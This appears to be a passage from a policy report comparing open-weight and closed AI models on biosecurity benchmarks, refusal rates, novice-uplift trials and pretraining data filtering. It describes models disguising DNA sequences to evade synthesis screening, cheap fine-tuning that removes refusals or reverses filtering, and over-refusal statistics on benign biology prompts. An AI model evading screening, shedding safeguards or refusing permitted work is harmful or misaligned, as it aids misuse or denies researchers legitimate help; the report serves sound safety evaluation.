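Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the widest public comparison of open-weight models on these tests. The American company tested its own open-weight model, Beam, and twelve others. The table below also includes Meta's results for two older open-weight models and the scores that OpenAI and SecureBio reported for closed models. Scores are percentages, and dashes mark missing figures.

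| Model | Released | VCT, text only | MBCT | HPCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 21–22 | 33 | 31 | 14 |
| GPT-5 (closed, flagged) | August 2025 | 46.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, flagged) | April 2026 | – | 56.2 | 64.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 25.7 | 38.5 | 33.2 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 40.7 | 47.4 | 48.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 52.0 | – | – | 38.2 |
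| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 56.4 | – | 60.7 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2026 | – | 59.0 | 60.0 | 43.4 |
| Beam | November 2026 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 37.9 |

In mid-2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored only slightly higher than the experts on the VCT, a virology test. A year later, the leading Chinese models scored more than twice as high as the experts and had overtaken GPT-5's text-only score. Reflection AI used a newer edition of the test with 107 text-only questions, while Meta used one with 101. The experts scored almost the same on both, so they are probably about equally hard.

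The order of the models near the top means little. With only about a hundred questions, a score can change a lot depending on which ones are on the test, and Meta's margins of error on the VCT were about 8 points either way. GLM-5.2 led GPT-5 by 10 points, so it is safer to conclude that the open-weight models have reached GPT-5's level in virology than that they have clearly passed it.

Whether open-weight models match GPT-5.5 depends on the test. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored about 3 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a test of routine laboratory methods (MBCT). GPT-5.5 had beaten every earlier closed model that answered most of the questions, so Kimi K3 was at most three months behind closed models on this test. On a test about dangerous human pathogens (HPCT), the best open-weight models scored about 4 points lower than GPT-5.5, though their scores come from a newer release of the test.

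The gap was widest on rare specialist knowledge (WCB). Kimi K3 scored 47.9%, below both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and it scored 56.2% on the questions it did not refuse. That puts Kimi K3 more than seven months behind, although Reflection AI and SecureBio graded the free-form answers separately and one may have been stricter.

These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the full VCT, because Reflection AI used a new edition of the test and left out the 172 of its 279 questions that need an image. GLM-5.2's 56.4% is therefore not evidence that it is better than GPT-5.5 at virology.

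Claude Opus 4 is also hard to place. SecureBio found that it refused to answer more than half of the MBCT questions and over 90% of the HPCT questions, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it did answer. Those may have been easier, since a model trained to avoid dangerous topics will mostly answer harmless questions. Opus 4 may also have known more biology than its overall scores suggest, in which case the open-weight models took longer to catch up with it than with GPT-5.

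High scores for rival models helped Reflection AI, which had to show that Beam added little danger beyond that of models people could already download. But it ran every model at its highest reasoning setting and applied the same scoring rules to all. Contamination is also less likely to explain the scores than it would be on public benchmarks, because *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the three companion tests as non-public. If anything, the scores slightly understate what the models know, because Reflection AI counted any refusal on the multiple-choice tests as a wrong answer.

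### Designing DNA and planning a weapon

A model that answers questions well may still fail at a task with many steps. Reflection AI therefore also ran two tasks from ABC-Bench, SecureBio's test of models working as agents with software tools. In one, the model had to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could reassemble. GLM-5.2 and two other open-weight models succeeded on every attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved each of the ten sequences at least once.

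In the other, harder task, the model had to disguise a sequence so that the screening tools that catch dangerous DNA orders would miss it, while keeping a workable way to recover the original. Kimi K3 had the highest average, 46.2% of the available marks, and produced the only design that all three graders scored as perfect. In an earlier SecureBio test of the same skill, Claude Opus 4 never managed to both evade screening and keep the original recoverable.

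On this narrow skill, an open-weight model may have done something that a flagged model could not do a year earlier. The evidence is weak because the test used only ten sequences, nobody ordered any DNA, and the graders, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were also among the models being tested.

Reflection AI's trial with people came closer to what the thresholds describe. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which researchers have already reconstructed and described in the scientific literature. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans on 14 indicators. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users averaged 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

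The trial's design cannot support Reflection AI's firm conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. Every participant had a model, so there was no group without one to measure uplift against. The participants came from non-scientific fields and had at most an undergraduate education, which is less training than the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds have. The trial does suggest that someone with no scientific background would usually fail to write a usable plan in an afternoon with Kimi K3. One person in the group of ten did much better, but the group is too small to tell whether that result was chance or whether a capable minority could do the same.

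### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

In August 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the two closed models in both. It refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve both research and weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

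The finding agrees with Reflection AI's scores and comes from a group that does not sell a model. But "a few months" covers hacking and biology together, with no separate figure for biology. A lag counted from Opus 4.7 would also be hard to interpret. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7's biological risk effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6's. If so, an open-weight model that matched one in biology would match both, and its lag would be longer if counted from Opus 4.6.

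SaferAI's Henry Papadatos drew a different lesson from the refusals: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly weaker model that answers every question may help someone planning an attack more than a stronger one that refuses to discuss the subject.

### Where the four-month figure comes from

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only "around 4 months" ahead of open-weight ones. SecureBio used the figure to argue that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can download a capable and permissive alternative. Readers could easily mistake the figure for a biological measurement because the post is about biology.

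SecureBio's figure for the lag probably describes general ability rather than biology specifically. SecureBio gave no source for it and wrote of "capabilities" without limiting them to biology. The number matches Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026, which came from an index of general ability. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a post on AI and biology, pointed out that this estimate also used a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed leader in at least 5% of them. A model could therefore count as having caught up while losing in most of the resamples, which makes the lag look shorter.

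SecureBio could have calculated a lag specific to biology. Its public dashboard of test results launched with a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index, but SecureBio did not connect the four-month figure to the biology index.

As a rough check, the scores in the table put Kimi K3 at most three months behind on routine laboratory methods and more than seven months behind on rare specialist knowledge. Four months is a reasonable middle value, but the lag is much longer in the kinds of biology that open-weight models know less well.

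### Inferring biological ability from general ability

Few people have access to SecureBio's tests, so many judgements about open-weight models rely on an indirect argument:

1. An open-weight model performs about as well as a particular closed model on general tests.
2. The closed model's developer flagged it for biology.
3. Models with about the same general ability have about the same ability in biology.
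4. The open-weight model is therefore probably near the flagged level in biology.

CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a successor to the flagged GPT-5. But CAISI did not measure biological ability separately, so its results don't show whether GLM-5.2 has reached the flagged level in biology. GPQA, one of its science tests, mixes biology with chemistry and physics. CAISI's only test specific to biology measured whether models would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

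The evidence that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 is fairly good. However, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 only as a precaution, and Google flagged Deep Think but later cleared it, so a model can match a flagged one without having crossed a danger threshold. Still, if OpenAI was right to be cautious about GPT-5, the same caution is reasonable for GLM-5.2.

The weakest premise is that models with equal general ability have equal ability in biology. It fits the results on practical virology well. GLM-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-5 on the VCT, as one would expect from CAISI's general results. The premise fits less well for rare knowledge. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability at its release but more than seven months behind on World-Class Biology. Beam's results vary even within biology. It ranked eighth of the 13 models on both routine laboratory methods and rare knowledge, and first, by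 a fraction of a point, on dangerous pathogens.

A developer can also deliberately remove dangerous biology from the training data. A model trained that way could be excellent at mathematics and software but weak at the biology that matters for weapons. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio supplied datasets and lists of dangerous topics for such filtering, and that these were used in designing several frontier models. Reflection AI's filtering for Beam did not target particular dangers, which may help explain the model's high pathogen score.

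Another reason for doubt is that making a weapon is a very long task, and open-weight models tend to fall further behind on long tasks than on short questions. A model that matches GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions could still be worse at guiding someone through months of failed experiments. The written tests would then make open-weight models look closer to the flagged level than they are.

Results on hacking cannot substitute for results on biology. AISI measured the lag only on cyber tasks, and models could easily progress faster in one field than in the other. Developers can run an attack on a computer thousands of times and train the model on what worked, whereas a laboratory experiment takes days and costs money.

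### What developers tested, and what remains unmeasured

Every score for a Chinese model in the table comes from an American company. The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on the model's safeguards. China's independent evaluators have not filled this gap either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's (2026) February update to its frontier risk assessment covered hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology.

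Reflection AI and Meta, both developers of open-weight models, have published detailed biological tests. Meta tested Code World Model, a small model for programming, before releasing its weights. Meta used SecureBio's tests and two of its own, which contain questions about harmless organisms that behave like dangerous ones in the laboratory. Code World Model scored no higher than three other open-weight models on nearly every test, and about the same as human experts on the VCT, MBCT and HPCT.

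Both companies compared their models only with other open-weight models. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, meaning under its framework that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating does not show whether these models have reached the flagged level, because Beam could earn it even if both Beam and Kimi K3 were above the threshold.

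They also tested the models more or less as an ordinary user would find them. A serious attacker could remove the refusals and train the model further on biology. Meta excluded this kind of retraining because it assumed the attacker would not be an expert in language models, but said it intended to explore it later. Testers have started to look at versions of closed models without refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes results for a version of that model that OpenAI supplied with its refusals removed. Making such a version of an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's permission.

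Human experts have also examined closed models more. Three SecureBio biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. They judged that it could help experts with sophisticated planning, and found that its refusals sometimes contained useful parts of the answer. Reflection AI reported no comparable questioning of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro in biology.

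The largest gap in the evidence concerns uplift, which is how much a model improves on what people can do without it. None of Reflection AI, Meta, SaferAI and CAISI compared novices who had an open-weight model with novices who had only the internet. Anthropic made this kind of comparison with its own model before it flagged Claude Opus 4. None of the four checked whether people could carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory, either. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials intended for models more capable than Beam.

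## What safeguards do open-weight models carry?

Tests of biology and hacking measure what a model can do. Developers use separate training to control which requests it will answer, so one model may explain a dangerous procedure that another with the same knowledge of virology refuses to explain. Most of the open-weight models that came close to GPT-5.5 on written biology tests answer the majority of dangerous questions.

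Downloaded models keep model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, but not the system-level ones that run on the developer's servers. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can put its own classifier in front of it, but the freely available ones are poor. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that most of them did no better than chance on 73 problems, missing dangerous tasks and blocking legitimate research, and that the best scored 58%. Someone who runs a model privately has no reason to install a classifier.

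### How often models refuse

SecureBio built a benchmark called BioTIER to measure whether AI models refuse biology prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and other experts reviewed each one in three rounds. The prompts fall into three groups.

| Group | Prompts | Typical subjects | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, apart from vetted safety testers |
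| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky topics | Everyone |

A model that serves the general public should therefore refuse 398 of the prompts and answer 144. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. They counted refusals by either the model or the provider's filter, and three small AI models voted on unclear cases. They also counted answers that gave only general background as refusals, but not answers that gave the dangerous details with a warning.

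Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, at 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 5.6%. Every open-weight model refused less than half. Reflection AI later ran the same prompts on 13 open-weight models, including its own. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | SecureBio, first run | SecureBio, 2 July 2026 | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
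| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 96.4 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 94.9 | 95.0 | – |
| Grok 4.20 (closed) | 80.2 | 68.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 67.2 | 52.3 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 45.5 | 73.5 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 47.1 | – | 61.3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 33.4 | – | 35.9 or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open) | 5.6 | – | – |
| Muse Glimmer (open) | – | – | 77.1 |
| Beam (open) | – | – | 64.6 |
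| Kimi K3 (open) | – | – | 35.9 or less |

By Reflection AI's figures, three open-weight models now refuse more than half of dangerous prompts. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, scored 14 points higher than in SecureBio's run. Its weights had not changed, so the difference must come from the testing. Reflection AI used AI models as judges, including gpt-oss-120b itself. If the other scores are also 14 points too high, Beam refuses almost exactly half of the prompts and Muse Glimmer still refuses well over half.

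Muse Glimmer is also small, with 30 billion parameters against Beam's 501 billion (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). The other ten models in Reflection AI's comparison, including Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, all refused 35.9% or less. Except for Beam, the open-weight models with the highest biology scores are therefore among those that refuse least.

The test includes benign prompts because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones but be useless to a medical student or a vaccine researcher. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share of any model, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The harmless questions they failed to answer were mostly ones that resembled dangerous ones, so the effect on ordinary biology work is smaller than those figures suggest.

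Reflection AI faced the same trade-off when it trained Beam. On its own safety test, one stage of training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage reversed much of both changes, leaving refusals of harmful requests about 3.5% higher than at the start and answers to harmless ones about 1.6% lower.

BioTIER records whether a model answers, without checking whether the answer is right, so DeepSeek-V3.1's low score does not show that its answers would help anyone. The prompts are single questions in English, with no jailbreaks or long conversations, so a model with a high score might still give dangerous answers under those conditions. Nearly all the models were weak on one subject, which SecureBio keeps secret, and most of the 52 answered every prompt about it. That subject accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous answers from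 each of the four most cautious models.

Marshall and colleagues also tested how much a person gains by trying several models in turn. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total to only 388. Four leading closed models together answered about 60%, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, answered no prompts that the other three hadn't.

### Closed safeguards change from month to month

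Closed models' safeguards also fail, and their strength varies over time. When SecureBio repeated the test on four closed models in July, only Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same result as a few weeks before. GPT-5.5 had dropped by 15 percentage points, to within about five points of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology, but in the July test its public version answered nearly half of the dangerous prompts.

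Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the other way, from 45.5% to 73.5%. None of its refusals in the first run came from a filter on Google's service, but almost all of them did in July, so Google had evidently added a system-level safeguard. The share of benign prompts that Gemini answered barely changed, which is good evidence that a developer can block more dangerous requests without refusing many legitimate ones.

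Google made this repair within weeks and without a new model. Z.ai cannot patch downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, so they will keep refusing about a third of SecureBio's dangerous prompts, or fewer if their owners modify the model. A developer can also weaken a hosted model's safeguards, as GPT-5.5's decline shows.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, examined GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its abilities. It compared models as people would encounter them, leaving the classifiers on for the American models and running GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers with nothing added. The comparison therefore reflects all of each model's protections and does not show how much of the difference comes from training. GLM-5.2 might also behave differently on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

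GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models did. SecureBio similarly found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30% of the dangerous BioTIER prompts.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how they were worded. CAISI wrote 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in up to 300 messages on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. Nothing in these tasks signals bad intent, and a security researcher might have good reasons to ask for the same work. Similarly, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2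 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The model's training seems to have taught it to recognise malicious wording much better than dangerous work.

All these results come from prompting alone. CAISI warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so it treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The same warning applies to Muse Glimmer and Beam. A high refusal score for an open-weight model describes how it responds to users who leave it unmodified, and these may well include impulsive or unskilled users.

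Refusals are easy to remove because developers add them late in training. The model picks up nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns from trillions of tokens of text. The developer then teaches it how to behave, including what to refuse. The knowledge behind a refused answer stays in the weights, and a little further training can bring it out again. Even retraining for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals by accident.

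### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The main alternative is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea, using language models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program first checked every document against a list of terms typical of dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the total.

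They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the public test of hazardous knowledge. In its usual format, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they removed the questions that models could guess and added a harder format that hides the answer choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

More importantly for open release, the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. A step is one small adjustment of the weights. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly broke the other safeguards tested in the same experiment.

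Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and did about as well as unfiltered ones when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A second technique, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, helped against this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model would add little. That argument seems too reassuring about novices, who may need the document explained to them.

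Ten thousand steps of retraining is also cheap, at roughly $50 a run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated this price in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* from published computing times of about ten hours per run on a single high-end chip. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, which may be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

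Where the missing data is public, filtering offers much less protection. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out all proteins from viruses. This made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, but they stayed about as good on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences, which are mostly in public databases, restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. However, that model needed at least three times as much computing power to recover as one about a fifth of its size, so reversing the filter could become expensive for much larger models.

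Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe an even weaker result for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Less than an hour of retraining on one chip restored the model's ability to model such viruses. The researchers could detect some of this knowledge inside the model even before retraining. They add that Evo 2's predictions are too unreliable to weaponize easily.

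Newer methods may last longer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which takes out more of the unwanted knowledge for the same damage to neighbouring subjects. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they targeted medical knowledge as a stand-in. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For removing whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

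Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which counts against the common objection that a model has to know about a danger to refuse questions about it. A developer can therefore use filtering and refusal training in the same model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, on top of filtering. To undo the effect in a model with one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Nobody has shown that results from small models and a harmless subject carry over to weapons knowledge in a model the size of Kimi K3.

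Filtering training data suits open release better than refusals do. It needs no server and no cooperation from the user, and clever wording cannot draw out knowledge that the model does not have. An attacker who wants to undo the filtering must know what is missing and collect good material on it, which is hardest for the novices that the closed developers' thresholds are about. But one skilled person could retrain the model and publish it for everyone else.

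Open-weight developers have made only limited use of targeted filtering. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Reflection AI plans to filter for particular dangers, but only in future models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what it had removed or how well the filter had worked.

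Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including the scientists who need it. Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving only the Catastrophe Avoidance material out of training, and giving verified researchers access to the dual-use material. The developer of a closed model can do that by checking who the user is, but an open-weight developer has to decide for all users at once whether to train the model on how to engineer a virus. Some researchers are trying to get around this by concentrating the risky knowledge in a small part of the model during training. A developer could then remove that part from the public weights and keep a complete version for approved laboratories.

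## Do high test scores mean a real rise in danger?

On written biology tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 do about as well as models that OpenAI flagged. That matters only if the tests measure a real obstacle to making a biological weapon. Someone trying to start an epidemic would have to get materials and equipment, keep cells alive for weeks, notice when an experiment had gone wrong, and avoid attracting attention. Identifying true statements about someone else's failed experiment, as these tests require, is a small part of that. High scores may therefore indicate less danger than they seem to, both for open-weight models and for the models OpenAI flagged.

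### What a written test can rule out

Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight developers in June 2025, weeks after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. They concluded that written tests are much better at ruling danger out than at showing it. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide anyone through it, but a high score doesn't settle whether it could, because real projects are messier than any set of questions.

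An invented example shows how a low score on such a test can be much stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerously helpful to novices, and that 95% of dangerous models would beat human experts on the test, but so would 70% of harmless ones. A model that falls short of the experts then has only a 4% chance of being dangerous (0.01/0.25). For a model that beats them, the chance rises from 20% to just 25% (0.19/0.75). In a METR post (2026), one of the organisers of a large laboratory trial made the same point, writing that developers used to rely on low scores to help rule out risk, but can't do so now that models beat experts on most of the tests.

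Ho and Berg rated the VCT the most informative written test because it asks about practical virology. LAB-Bench, an older set of laboratory questions, includes published protocols with an error inserted for the model to find, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Trials in which people draft plans are closer to the real task, but developers published so little about the scoring that outsiders could hardly interpret the results.

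None of these tests fully answered the sceptics' two main objections, that some skills come only from doing the work by hand and that a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought the first objection somewhat overstated, since expert virologists do not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. They responded to the second by noting that many people already have access to a laboratory.

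They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards to Opus 4. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's policy calls for caution when the tests are inconclusive. By the same reasoning, the high scores of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 remove one reason to think the models are harmless, but do not show that either is dangerous.

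### The same models on paper and in the laboratory

Two trials released in February 2026 let novices use the leading closed models of mid-2025, mainly OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models. One trial took place on computers and the other in a laboratory, and their results were very different.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with only internet access got about 5% right, and those who also had the models got about 17%, roughly three and a half times as many. The researchers estimated that the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the expert average, and those without scored 5.1%.

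The effect is large, but only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, did the written tests. The other 47 did the coding and design tasks. On one of these tasks, a long virology problem, the models made no clear difference (53% with them, 58% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone was given the key research paper at the start. If they are right, much of the models' help on other tasks may have been in finding the right source.

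The laboratory trial was larger and took much longer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The only teaching they received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

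Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three stand in for reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen beforehand, was how many people completed all of those three.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

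The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

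Earlier laboratory trials were too small to add much evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists two, which had eight and ten participants.

### Why the models helped so little

Manual skill is the obvious explanation. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT likewise found that scientists use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

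But manual skill was a weaker barrier than the organisers had expected. They had thought cell culture would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

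Bad advice explains part of the result. SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right fragments from a list, a problem a computer can solve. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, 12 of whom finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate for the manual part was up to 41% (12/29). The original count implied a rate of 21% (12/56), which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

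Sixty people in the AI group got as far as ordering materials. If all of them had received good advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right fragments despite poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift.

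Participants also used the models less effectively than they could have. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In the computer trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the test of routine laboratory methods, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. An attacker who learned when to defer to the model might do much better than the average volunteer.

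Newer models still have trouble choosing the next step in a laboratory project. In *LabBench* (a different test from LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the knowledge to do so, but a novice would be badly placed to supply that hint. The grading follows what the laboratory did, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

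### A rule for deciding when a threshold has been crossed

Even in a well-run trial, researchers have to decide how large an effect must be to count. In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, mostly Amazon researchers, proposed criteria to set before a study begins, covering who may take part, what kind of attack participants have to plan, and what counts as material uplift.

Participants must have some scientific training but no completed degree in the field. The attack must aim at 100 or more casualties. Experts who don't know which plans had AI help then score each stage of every plan. A model provides material uplift if, on at least one measure, its users' scores exceed the control scores by a statistically significant margin of at least 10% of the scale. This must hold both for plans that people wrote with the model from the start and for plans they wrote alone and then revised with it.

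Three further criteria concern the quality and reliability of the help. At least 10% of the plans must contain expert-level instruction, more than 70% must involve practical technical guidance from the model, and experts must estimate a chance of success above a rate based on past plots. For biology, that rate is 26%, because 23 of 89 known plots ended in the release of an agent. A model exceeds the threshold only if it meets every criterion.

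Gupta and colleagues applied the rule to an unnamed model before its release, with 527 participants across the four CBRN fields. Compared with an ordinary search engine, the model gave no material uplift in biology. Experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans as containing expert-level instruction, but the technical experts gave the plans an average 7% chance of releasing an agent. The model gave material uplift only in the radiological field. The developer then retrained the model and updated its filters, and it was below the thresholds in a repeat test.

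Fixing the rule in advance stops a developer from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results, but this rule makes uplift hard to find. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but added little to an existing one would not qualify. The strict correction for testing many measures at once also makes it easier to miss a modest effect. The reliability criterion does not measure what the model added, because it compares AI-assisted plans with historical plots instead of the control group's plans. It also uses the lower of two expert panels' estimates. The specialists in terrorist operations put the chance of release at 25%, almost at the threshold.

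The more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the plans. Experts judged only how convincing the plans looked, so the study could not detect the gap between making a plan and carrying it out that the laboratory trial had found.

### What the trials could have missed

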